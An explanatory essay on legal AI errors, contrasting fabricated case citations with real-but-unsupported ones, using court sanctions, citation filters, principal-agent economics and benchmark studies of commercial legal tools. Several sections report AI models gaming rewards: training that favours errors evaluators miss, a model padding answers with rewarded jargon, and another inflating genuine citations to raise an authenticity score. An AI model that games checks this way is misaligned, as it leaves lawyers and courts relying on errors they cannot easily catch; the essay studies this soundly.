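# Does removing detectable hallucinations from legal AI leave or create errors that are harder to detect?

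## Which AI errors in legal work are easy to detect, and which are not?

Lawyers use generative AI, software that writes text on request, to research the law and draft court filings. Some of what it writes is false but reads like ordinary legal prose. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 after they relied on judicial decisions that ChatGPT had made up and stood by those cases when the other side could not find them.

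Castel found in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that six of the decisions cited in the brief did not exist. The airline's lawyers had discovered the problem when they tried to look them up. In the same reply, they reported that the few cases they could locate did not support the points for which the brief cited them. Vendors of legal research tools and developers of the underlying models have since worked to prevent invented cases. It is less clear how this work affects the description of real cases, which briefs may now get wrong as often as before or more often.

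### What a citation claims

American courts decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer who states a rule of law has to name the decision it comes from. A typical reference is Production Resources Group v. NCT Group, 863 A.2d 772, 802 (Del. Ch. 2004). This is a 2004 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery that begins on page 772 of volume 863 of the Atlantic Reporter, a series of printed reports. The number 802, called the pinpoint, is the page the lawyer is relying on.

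A lawyer who puts this reference after a sentence claims that the decision exists at that location, that it says what the sentence says, and that it does so on page 802. Quotation marks add the claim that the court used those exact words. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and checking them takes two kinds of work. An existence check means looking up whether the source exists and the reference details are right. A support check means reading the cited passage to see whether it backs the claim.

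Whoever signs a filing must do both. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, which Delaware's Court of Chancery mirrors, signers certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Some courts now state this duty explicitly. In May, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the state's filing rules so that signers represent that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

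### Several kinds of error in one motion

Daniel Jaiyong An, representing himself in a Delaware suit against the company Archblock, asked the court to order Archblock to hand over evidence. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), Vice Chancellor Lori W. Will reviewed the legal authorities he cited, found problems with several, and concluded that he had probably used generative AI without checking its output.

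The crudest error is a fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or article that does not exist. An's opponents accused him of this, but Will's own examples all involve real cases, although she could not find two of his quotations anywhere. The fake decision at the centre of *Mata* is a clearer example. The lawyers cited Varghese v. China Southern Airlines at 925 F.3d 1339, where a different case, J.D. v. Azar, appears. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover this in perhaps a minute, without legal training.

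Even this simple check can go wrong. The number may lead to a real decision, as it did here, so the checker also has to compare the name. The database may also contain the fake case. Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his order as an exhibit, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American research services, at first loaded its full text with working links to other fake cases. Both removed it within days. A checker can also ignore the result. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, searched for Varghese, failed to find it, and did not say so.

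Checking that a case exists does not catch an invented quotation attributed to it. An's motion attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks. Deutsch is a real decision about a receiver who wanted an arrest warrant for contempt, but it does not contain that sentence. Will then searched all the state and federal cases on Westlaw for the wording and found it only in An's motion. She got the same result for a quotation he had attributed to NCT Group. A checker can detect this kind of error by opening the opinion and searching for the phrase, which takes a few minutes per quotation. Finding out whether the words come from some other case requires a wider search.

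Lawyers can fail to check quotations against the cited opinions even when they are trying to be careful. In a maritime case in New York, counsel looked up their authorities on LexisNexis and confirmed that the decisions were real and relevant, but never compared the quotations with the opinions. Two of the quotations were fictitious. The lawyers' account, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), describes more than eleven rounds of revision in about a week, none of which included that comparison.

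Jeffrey Ehrlich (2026), a California appellate specialist, considers invented quotations the hardest AI errors to detect in *How AI introduces errors into your documents*. He nearly filed one himself, a pithy line that summarised a holding he had already verified, in words the court never wrote. Such a quotation is hard to spot when reading a brief because the substance is right and the style matches. It is easier to detect with software such as Westlaw's QuickCheck, which compares quoted language in a brief with the text of the cited opinions.

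No such comparison exists for an unsupported citation, a reference to a real source that does not say what the brief cites it for. For example, An cited Terramar Retail Centers v. Marion #2-Seaport Trust for the proposition that the court has broad discretion in disputes over discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence. Terramar concerned a motion to dismiss and had nothing to do with discovery. A reader could learn this by skimming the opinion, but An's proposition is so familiar that a busy reader has little reason to open the case.

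Terramar is also one of the easier errors of its kind to detect, because the subject was wrong. Errors are harder to detect when the cited case does address the right subject. The Ninth Circuit's order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), which disciplined two lawyers over AI errors in their briefs, separates "fabrications" (cases or quotations that do not exist) from "inaccuracies" (real authorities that do not support the statement). In the extracts in Reason's *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations*, the judges list the common forms of inaccuracy in the newest tools: misreading a holding, presenting an argument the court rejected as the court's own view, and disregarding which courts bind which. They add that some inaccuracies are hard to tell apart from poor legal reasoning.

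To detect one of these errors, the checker has to read enough of the opinion to know who is speaking and what the court decided, and sometimes has to read other cases too. If a lookup takes a minute and a proper reading takes an hour, checking thirty citations takes half an hour by lookup and most of a working week by reading. These figures are rough, but the gap would still be wide if they were off by half.

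A later dispute before Will shows how easily an error that a quick check would catch can become one that takes more work to find. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a brief contained invented quotations. The day after their opponents pointed this out, the lawyers filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but left the descriptions of the cases unchanged. It still cited a decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit to support a general remark about the financial interests of fiduciaries, an idea that appears nowhere in the decision. A tool that compares quotations would have caught the invented quotations in the original brief but missed the unsupported description in the corrected one. Will later fined the signing partner $2,500, and Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that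 she rejected the defence that the cited cases were at least real.

An had similarly conceded in his reply that some quotations were paraphrases but insisted that the principles were "directly relevant and on point". Will called that untrue and denied his motion for good, though she would otherwise have been inclined to let him try again. Her *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) then required him to swear, in any later filing prepared with AI, that each citation is accurate and that the authority supports the proposition it is cited for.

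Some errors escape both checks because they are not in the citations. Ehrlich describes drafts in which the model silently changed a date, a dollar amount or which party was the plaintiff. He also warns about research that stops as soon as the AI has supplied a case for the desired proposition. Every citation in the resulting brief may be sound, but the brief may omit a contrary decision that only fresh research would find.

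### Detectable by whom?

All of these errors can be detected in principle. This section calls an error visible if a quick check exposes it, and hidden if a particular checker, with the time and sources they have, accepts it as correct. The same false sentence can be hidden from the lawyer who signs a brief and visible to the judge who reads it.

Time is the most obvious constraint on checking. The New York lawyers with the two false quotations were answering an urgent request for an injunction. Access to sources also matters. Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its subscription to a smaller service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. He confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases there. He testified that when he couldn't find others, he assumed they were unpublished or hard to get. Castel did not accept this as an excuse, but a failed search is weaker evidence that a case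 is fake when the database is incomplete.

Legal expertise can make errors easier or harder to detect. The Ninth Circuit judges compare the typical inaccuracies to the mistakes of a first-semester law student, which suggests that a trained lawyer who reads the case will see them. Ehrlich worries about the trained lawyer who reads only the brief. Such a reader knows how courts write and what they tend to hold, and so accepts a plausible sentence more readily. Ehrlich's evidence is his own practice, so it shows that this can happen to an expert but is little help in estimating how often it does.

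Two readers of the same document can find very different errors. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authority in a motion to dismiss, including cases that did not support the proposition, cases from the wrong jurisdiction and inaccurate quotations, while opposing counsel had flagged one quotation. In the Ninth Circuit case, the government's answering brief did not mention even the two invented decisions. An opponent may notice an error and have reasons not to raise it, so silence is weak evidence that nobody noticed. Still, a fabricated citation goes undetected until someone looks it up.

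### Where developers can suppress errors

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern, and a model that has learned it can produce a convincing case name, volume and page even when there is no record of such a decision. Developers can intervene in the model's later training, in the material it receives before it answers, and in the text it produces.

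Post-training follows this first stage and shapes how the model answers people. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, including some that admit ignorance. They also commonly use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Evaluators choose the better of two answers to the same question, and from many such choices the reward model learns to score new answers. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score predicts approval, which is not quite the same as measuring truth. An invented case will lower an answer's score if evaluators look up case names, but a misdescribed case may not if they never open the opinions.

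Retrieval means fetching documents from a database and giving them to the model before it answers. If a lawyer asks about tolling a limitations period, for example, the system searches a library of real decisions and gives the model the most relevant passages. This makes invented cases much less likely, but the model still writes its answer word by word, and retrieval alone does not prevent it from writing a case name that was not in the documents. The model can also describe the right passage incorrectly, as Ehrlich points out. Tests of commercial tools with retrieval found errors in roughly a sixth to a third of answers.

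A filter is a program that looks up each citation in a finished draft and flags or removes those that match nothing, which automates the existence check. It can also compare quotations with their sources. Lookup alone cannot perform a support check, because something has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the sentence. A developer who wants that check has to add a second model, which can also make mistakes, or leave the job to the lawyer. The outcome also depends on what the system does when a citation fails. It may delete the whole claim, or it may keep the claim and search for a real case to cite. The two lawyers in the Ninth Circuit case did the latter by hand. They asked to replace their invented Eduardo v. Garland with a real decision, Udo v. Garland, and called the original a typographical error. The new citation would pass any existence check, but a reader would have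 to open Udo to learn whether it supports the sentence.

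## What would it mean for errors to shift from visible to hidden?

If Udo v. Garland does not support the sentence the two lawyers cited it for, they replaced a visible error with a hidden one. People can mean this when they say that AI errors are becoming harder to see, but they can also mean three other things, each requiring different evidence.

### Four different claims

Suppose a developer removes invented cases from a tool's output and changes nothing else. Hidden errors, such as unsupported citations, now make up a larger share of the remaining errors, though there are no more of them than before. This is a change of mix, and almost any fix that works better on one kind of error than on another will cause one. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), methods against hallucination work unevenly across kinds of error, and a single overall score does not show this.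 To establish a change of mix, researchers have to count each kind of error separately, on the same tasks, before and after the fix.

Substitution is the stronger claim that the fix replaces a visible error with a hidden one, rather than with a correct statement or a refusal. Error totals are weak evidence of substitution, because a newer tool may write longer answers with more citations and more errors of every kind. A better test is to ask the tool the same questions with and without the fix, and check what replaces each claim that had a fabricated citation.

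The researcher then has to read the new sources as well as look them up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), for example, covers only whether a source exists. A tool could do well on that measure with any amount of substitution. The researcher also has to count refusals separately. Only 35% of the recent papers surveyed in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer. A researcher who also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination will miss the benefit of a tool that refuses to answer where it used to invent something.

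Researchers also have to agree on what counts as fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a reference with a garbled author name as real if the other details identify one work, but counts a reference as fabricated if its identifier leads to a different work. If an earlier and a later study define fabrication differently, comparing them can suggest substitution that never took place.

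Selection for convincing errors means that training favours the wrong answers that evaluators accept. The model may make as many mistakes as before, but each is harder to spot. To test this, researchers can give wrong answers from before and after the training to equally skilled checkers with equal time, and compare the missed-error rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the checkers accept. They should compare errors of the same kind. Otherwise, removing easy errors raises the average missed-error rate even if the remaining errors are no harder to spot than before, and this looks like selection.

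With relaxed checking, the remaining errors are the same as before, but people look less carefully because visible errors have become rare. An invented case also serves as a warning, since a lawyer who finds one has good reason to read every other authority in the draft. To test this, an experimenter could plant the same unsupported citations in two sets of drafts, one with many invented cases and one with hardly any, and compare how many of the planted errors readers catch.

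Substitution can increase the number of hidden errors because it adds unsupported citations. Selection and relaxed checking can also increase it, because they lead readers to miss more of the unsupported citations that already exist. A change of mix cannot increase the number of hidden errors.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A batch of drafts contains 60 fabricated citations and 40 unsupported ones. Lawyers checking the drafts catch 95% of the fabricated citations and 30% of the unsupported ones. They miss 3 fabricated and 28 unsupported citations, so 31 errors reach the court.

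Now a filter removes all 60 fabricated citations and does nothing else. The lawyers still miss 28 of the 40 unsupported citations, so 28 errors reach the court instead of 31. This is an improvement, even though the share of errors in the drafts that the lawyers miss rises from 31% to 70%. Every error that reaches the court is now an unsupported citation, so a judge who saw only the filings might think that the errors had become more subtle. But the unsupported citations are no harder to check than before, and the lawyers are just as careful.

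The improvement is small because the lawyers were already catching 57 of the 60 fabricated citations, so the filter removes only 3 errors they would have missed. It also saves them the work of finding the other 57, and if they spend that time reading cases, they may catch more of the unsupported citations. But if the system replaces some of the removed citations with unsupported ones, the lawyers would miss 70% of the replacements. The gain would disappear once the system replaced more than 3/0.7, or about 4.3, of the 60 citations (about 7%).

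Alternatively, the system replaces nothing, but the lawyers catch fewer unsupported citations because those citations have become more convincing or because the lawyers check less carefully. If their catch rate falls from 30% to 22.5%, they miss 31 of the 40, as many errors as they missed before the filter. Smaller versions of both changes can also cancel the gain together, even if neither would alone.

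| Situation | Unsupported citations in the drafts | Share of these caught | Errors that reach the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter (with 60 fabricated citations) | 40 | 30% | 31 |
| Filter only | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| Filter, with 5% of removed citations replaced | 43 | 30% | 30.1 |
| Filter, with a lower catch rate | 40 | 26% | 29.6 |
| Filter, with both changes | 43 | 26% | 31.8 |
| Filter and better grounding | 30 | 30% | 21 |

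For the general case, let F be the number of fabricated citations before the fix and U the number of unsupported ones. Let f and u be the missed-error rates for each. The number of errors that get through is then F × f + U × u. After the fix there are no fabricated citations, but the system has replaced a share s of them with unsupported ones, and readers miss unsupported citations at a new rate v. The fix has made things worse if

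(U + s × F) × v > F × f + U × u.

If readers are as good at catching unsupported citations as before, v equals u and the condition simplifies to s > f / u, which doesn't depend on the numbers of citations. In the example, f / u is 0.05 / 0.70, the same 7%. If the lawyers had missed 20% of the fabricated citations instead of 5%, the system could have replaced up to about 29% of them with unsupported ones without increasing the number of undetected errors. Substitution is therefore a greater danger to readers who already look up every case. Someone who checks nothing already misses every error of both kinds, so replacing every fabricated citation with an unsupported one wouldn't increase the number they miss.

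If there is no substitution, s is zero and the condition becomes v > u + f × F / U. The relative numbers of citations matter in this case, because the more fabricated citations there were for each unsupported one, the more carelessness the gain can offset.

The last row of the table includes the effect of better grounding, which means tying what a model writes more closely to the sources it has received. Unlike the filter alone, better grounding may prevent unsupported citations as well as fabricated ones, which would reduce U on the left-hand side of the formula. If it removes 10 of the 40 unsupported citations, 21 errors reach the court. The system could then replace almost a quarter of the fabricated citations with unsupported ones before the number of errors reaching the court returned to its original level. Even if the lawyers stopped reading cases altogether, only 30 errors would get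 through. The result therefore depends heavily on whether work to prevent invented cases also makes the description of real ones more accurate, or makes it less accurate.

### The economic argument for substitution

One argument that it takes something away comes from the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which opponents fear will lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Another is paying factory workers by the piece, which can raise output but lower quality.

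The result depends on how the tasks compete for the worker's effort. In the main version of the model, how burdensome the work is depends only on the worker's total effort, so time spent on one task makes further time on any other more burdensome. A bonus for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The client can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and without any care the job is worthless. They assume the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides it, so he follows the client's wishes. A bonus for punctuality would draw all his effort to finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the client values punctuality and can measure it.

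Tasks can also help each other, and the model covers this too. When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best bonus for it depends on the quantity

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other. C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the unmeasured effort the employer loses for each extra unit of measured effort. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and the employer has to subtract this loss. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, so work on one makes the other easier and a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both.

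*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the argument to AI and warned that focusing narrowly on what a developer can measure may worsen what the developer cannot. For legal AI, the measured task would be citing cases that exist, and the unmeasured task would be describing them correctly. The argument predicts that effort will shift from the second task to the first if C₁₂ is positive.

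### Does a model have limited effort?

Because a model does not get tired, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) replaces the worker's limited effort with an assumed fixed budget of computation, which the model divides among the qualities of its answer. The reward leads the model to put effort into the qualities that the evaluation covers. The model puts effort into the others only to the extent that it has adopted the developer's actual goals. Wang and Huang prove from these assumptions that qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than would be ideal, and typically get less.

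Their paper is theoretical, with no experiments, and by "ideal" they mean the best division of the same budget. A model can fall short of this ideal and still describe cases better than it did before training, if the training has made it more capable overall. Whether hidden errors have increased depends on how the model compares with its earlier version, which the proof does not cover.

Some budgets of this kind do exist. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. Each response was limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), with the answer at the end. The rewarded material filled the space, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. One task did crowd out another, but any reader would notice the missing answer. The model also received no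 reward for being correct, which a developer of a commercial product would be unlikely to leave out.

The multitask argument may fit the companies better than their models, because developers' time is limited. A team that spends a year on citation lookup cannot spend that year on misread holdings. If customers can easily find invented cases but rarely open real ones, the vendor has a reason to prioritize citation lookup.

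A model can also raise its score without doing either task much better. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Chinese law and rewarded it for the share of its statute citations whose name, number and quoted text matched a real provision. When they kept this reward on throughout training, the share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had started citing the same genuine statutes repeatedly, and its average number of citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46.

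Multiplying these averages gives roughly 1.5 false citations per answer before and 0.8 after. The false share fell to a seventh of its earlier level, while the number per answer fell only to a little over half. A test for a shift in errors should therefore count errors per answer as well as shares. The experiment is not an example of substitution, since the application of statutes did not get worse. It is also an imperfect test of the multitask argument, because the training rewarded correct application too. Hu and colleagues got slightly better results, a score of 0.681 with 4.27 citations per answer, when they withdrew the authenticity reward after it stopped helping. This is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward for the measured task.

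### When one skill improves both tasks

The argument for substitution fails if the same skill prevents both kinds of error. A model that takes case names from retrieved opinions also has their text, which should help it describe them. A model that has learned to say when it has no authority for a claim should be less likely to invent a case or to cite a real one for more than it supports. Wang and Huang accept that effort on one quality can benefit another in this way, but maintain that this reduces the shortfall from the ideal without removing it. Even so, the number of unsupported citations could fall.

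Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, found signs of both patterns. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about Thai law from retrieved statutes. They rewarded one version only for its citations, which had to be in the right format, come from the retrieved statutes and match the correct ones. The citation score rose by 56%, but the answers covered 1.3% less of the reference answers than before training and scored 2.4% lower for consistency with them.

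In three other versions, the researchers also rewarded answer quality, and all three scores rose. The citation score reached 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.67 when they rewarded citations alone. Better answers therefore seem to have improved the citations, but not the reverse. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not allow for this, because C₁₂ is the same in both directions. However, the losses from rewarding citations alone were small and come from one model. On a harder set of tax questions, all three scores fell in that version and in one of the versions that also rewarded answers. The experiment gives some reason to reward answers along with citations, but only slight evidence that rewarding citations alone does harm.

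Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay piece rates often also monitor quality closely. Their other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the remaining tasks to another. A citation filter divides the work in this way. It checks the finished draft and does not affect the training of the model that wrote it, so the multitask argument gives no reason to expect worse descriptions of real cases. Substitution can still occur if the system then looks for a real case to replace a citation the filter removed.

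## What do retrieval and citation filters remove, and what is left?

The importance of such replacements depends on how many fabricated citations a filter still has to catch. Invented cases have become much rarer since *Mata*, but the decline has been uneven.

### How common are fabricated citations now?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, compared eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default free model at the time. They gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on real filings that had contained AI errors, and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the results. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and reference number belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late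 2025.

Newer models also put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times. The lowest figure was about 105, for a GPT-4o model. A lawyer may notice from memory that a brief misdescribes a landmark decision, but has to read an obscure one to find out. Unsupported citations could therefore become harder to spot even if models make them no more often. Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for the wrong point, so they did not measure this.

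Searching reduces fabrication further. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked every section they cited against the statute book. The best models almost never invented a section, even without searching. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models and two open-weight models from DeepSeek invented few or none. Some small models seldom or never used the tool and kept inventing sections. One of these was Qwen3-8B, which invented sections in 19.2% of its citations.

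Models that cannot search still do badly on American case law. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying case authorities from memory. On the tasks that depended most on finding the right case, 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. That figure counts any specific but wrong authority, not only fabricated ones, and it shows how much a legal product depends on its database.

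### Where an unsupported citation can enter

A product that uses both retrieval and a citation filter first retrieves documents, then drafts an answer, then looks up each citation. Vendors publish few details, and some products may combine or skip steps.

Unsupported citations can enter at the retrieval step. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool offered Luther v. Locke, a real 2010 order by a different judge. Retrieval systems commonly convert texts into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and fetch the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The researchers suspect that the order matched because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the order uses the word "judge" nine times in roughly 900 words.

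Lexis+ AI answered both of the study's questions about Wilgarten incorrectly, while GPT-4 answered both correctly without access to any documents. Two questions are weak evidence, but retrieval seems to have supplied a real citation for a false answer that GPT-4 did not give.

More often, the retrieved document is about the right subject but does not settle the point, or comes from the wrong jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls an on-topic source that does not support the claim a "near-miss authority." None of the answers it examined named an invented source, and every authority was on topic. An existence check would have passed all of them, so the paper separately scored whether the authority supported the claim in 42 claim-authority pairs.

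Even with the right document, the model can make errors when it drafts the answer. Westlaw's tool described Bragg v. Linden Research as a decision in which the court recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. The cited passage only reports that the defendant, the game's owner, had announced such a policy. The model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the documents, which *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls parametric leakage. If the system then cites a retrieved case for that statement, the case may not support it, even though the case is real and the statement may be true.

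The lookup will not catch any of these errors. It also fails to match some genuine citations because the database is incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* could neither confirm nor rule out 9.37% of its 16,263 legal citations. A strict filter would delete all of these, including the genuine ones, while a lenient filter would keep them all.

Wrong citations to statutes can pass a lookup even when the database is complete, because articles are numbered consecutively. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) covers Saudi and European data protection law, and most of the errors it found concerned the Saudi statute. For answerable questions about that statute, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. The most common error was being off by one. A nearby number usually belongs to a real article, so a lookup would accept many citations that the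 paper calls fabricated. Filtering by the model's stated confidence would do little better, since 91.1% of the fabrications had a stated confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1.

### What happens to a citation that fails

When a citation lookup fails, the safest response is to delete the claim along with the citation. The answer may then be incomplete, but it contains no new error. If the system deletes only the citation, the reader is left with a claim and no source to check it against.

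Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool did something similar with outdated cases. It seemed to write its statements first and then add citations, leaving out cases with a red flag, which Westlaw uses to mark a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. In one answer, the tool correctly described a rule about courts of equity, then added an exception without a citation. The exception's wording came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue, and that decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. If the researchers are right about the cause, the filter left the outdated rule in the answer but removed the citation whose flag would have alerted the reader.

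A system can also ask the model for another citation and repeat the lookup until it finds a real case. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that out of every 100 citations a model writes, 20 are fabricated, 20 are real but unsupported and 60 are sound. If each new attempt has the same odds, a quarter of the replacements will be unsupported, because the real citations divide 20 to 60. The finished drafts will contain 75 sound citations and 25 unsupported ones. More generally, if a is the share of fabricated citations and c the share of unsupported ones, the repeated lookups raise the unsupported share from c to

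c / (1 − a).

This is substitution, even though most of the replacements are sound. Here 25% of fabricated citations are replaced with unsupported ones, which is above the break-even point of about 7% for the lawyers in the earlier example. The true figure could well be higher than 25%, because a model is probably most likely to invent a case when no real case supports the claim, and any real case it then finds won't support the claim either. A second model that reads each replacement could reject some of these unsupported citations.

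### What "hallucination-free" guarantees

LexisNexis advertised that Lexis+ AI delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations connected to source documents". Taken literally, this means that a linked citation opens a real document. It does not cover statements without a link or guarantee that the document supports the sentence or is still good law. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet this description even if it linked to Brown v. Board of Education in reply to every question.

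In a more realistic example from their 2024 preprint, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI which standard applies to abortion regulations under the federal constitution. It answered with the "undue burden" test from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court had overruled two years earlier in Dobbs. It cited Planned Parenthood of the Heartland v. Reynolds, a real decision that describes the Casey test and that no court has overturned. Reynolds also carried a positive symbol from Shepard's, LexisNexis's service for checking whether a case is still good law. A lawyer who followed the link and looked at the symbol would have found nothing wrong.

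Vendors have used "hallucination" to mean different things. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations when he said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Another defined them as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. In mid-2024, LexisNexis clarified that it was not promising perfection, only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations.

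### The 2024 test of commercial tools

To test such claims, Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and filed them with a public registry before running the study. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4 without retrieval. They did this between March and May 2024, so the results describe the products as they were more than two years ago.

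Legally trained raters marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, even if it didn't affect the conclusion. The raters also checked the citations in correct answers. A correct answer was grounded if valid sources supported its main points, misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support them, and ungrounded if it gave no source. Incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinated, and refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. Another rater, who had not seen the original marks, agreed with those marks on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

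By this measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's tool on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. The table gives the underlying counts. Its third column excludes incomplete answers, and its last excludes the 30 factual questions.

| Tool | Hallucinated answers (of 202) | Incomplete answers (of 202) | Hallucinated share of complete answers | Hallucinated answers on the other 172 questions |
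|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34 | 37 | 21% | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34 | 128 | 46% | 30 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66 | 51 | 44% | 61 |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 87 | 17 | 47% | 70 |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low overall hallucination rate because it seldom gave a usable answer. When it and Westlaw's tool did answer, they were hardly more reliable than GPT-4, while Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable.

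The researchers compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and identified likely causes, sometimes more than one per answer. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Authorities that did not apply, for example because they came from the wrong court or a later decision had overruled them, contributed to 38% for Lexis+ AI and 23% for Westlaw's tool. Faulty reasoning about the documents was the main cause for Westlaw's tool, contributing to 61% of its hallucinated answers, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI. Agreeing with a user's mistaken premise was rarely a cause for either tool.

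One of the Westlaw errors concerned Robers v. United States, a Supreme Court decision about what a fraudster owes a lender. According to the tool, Robers established that a lender who receives the collateral for a loan has recovered part of the money. The Court held the opposite. The citation was real and the case was on topic, so only someone who read the opinion would have found the mistake.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower rate. The study also predates newer products, including LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025), as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes. The newer products are not free of such errors, since the Sixth Circuit found false quotations from real authorities in a brief that a lawyer's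 staff had prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the 17% to 33% range for commercial tools.

### Were there more hidden errors, or only a larger share?

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues for the claim that retrieval, database lookups and self-correction have made fabricated citations less common. The claim is probably true, but Magesh and colleagues do not report how many answers cited invented sources and how many misdescribed real ones.

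The researchers' instructions to raters included a label for invented sources, "Fabricated", but the raters graded citations only in answers that were otherwise correct. Even a complete set of labels would therefore not give the split. Someone would have to reread the answers, about half of which the researchers have released.

Lexis+ AI gave 34 hallucinated answers, so at most 34 contained a hidden error. For GPT-4 to have given fewer answers with hidden errors than Lexis+ AI, at least 54 of its 87 hallucinated answers would have to contain only visible errors, such as invented cases. This is possible for a model working from memory, but that is a large assumption. On these figures, Lexis+ AI probably reduced both visible and hidden errors.

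The case for Westlaw's tool is weaker. Much of its advantage over GPT-4 came from the factual questions, where a quick lookup exposes a wrong year or author. On the other 172 questions, Westlaw's tool gave 61 hallucinated answers and GPT-4 gave 70. If invented authorities were the only errors in even 10 of GPT-4's 70, and Westlaw's tool invented none, then Westlaw's tool gave more answers with hidden errors, 61 to 60.

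On some questions, Westlaw's tool probably gave more answers with hidden errors than GPT-4 did. The study included 20 questions about well-established rules and 30 about points the Supreme Court had decided. On these 50, Westlaw's tool gave 23 hallucinated answers and GPT-4 gave 8. Even if all 8 of GPT-4's contained hidden errors, Westlaw's tool gave more such answers unless at least 15 of its 23 contained only visible errors.

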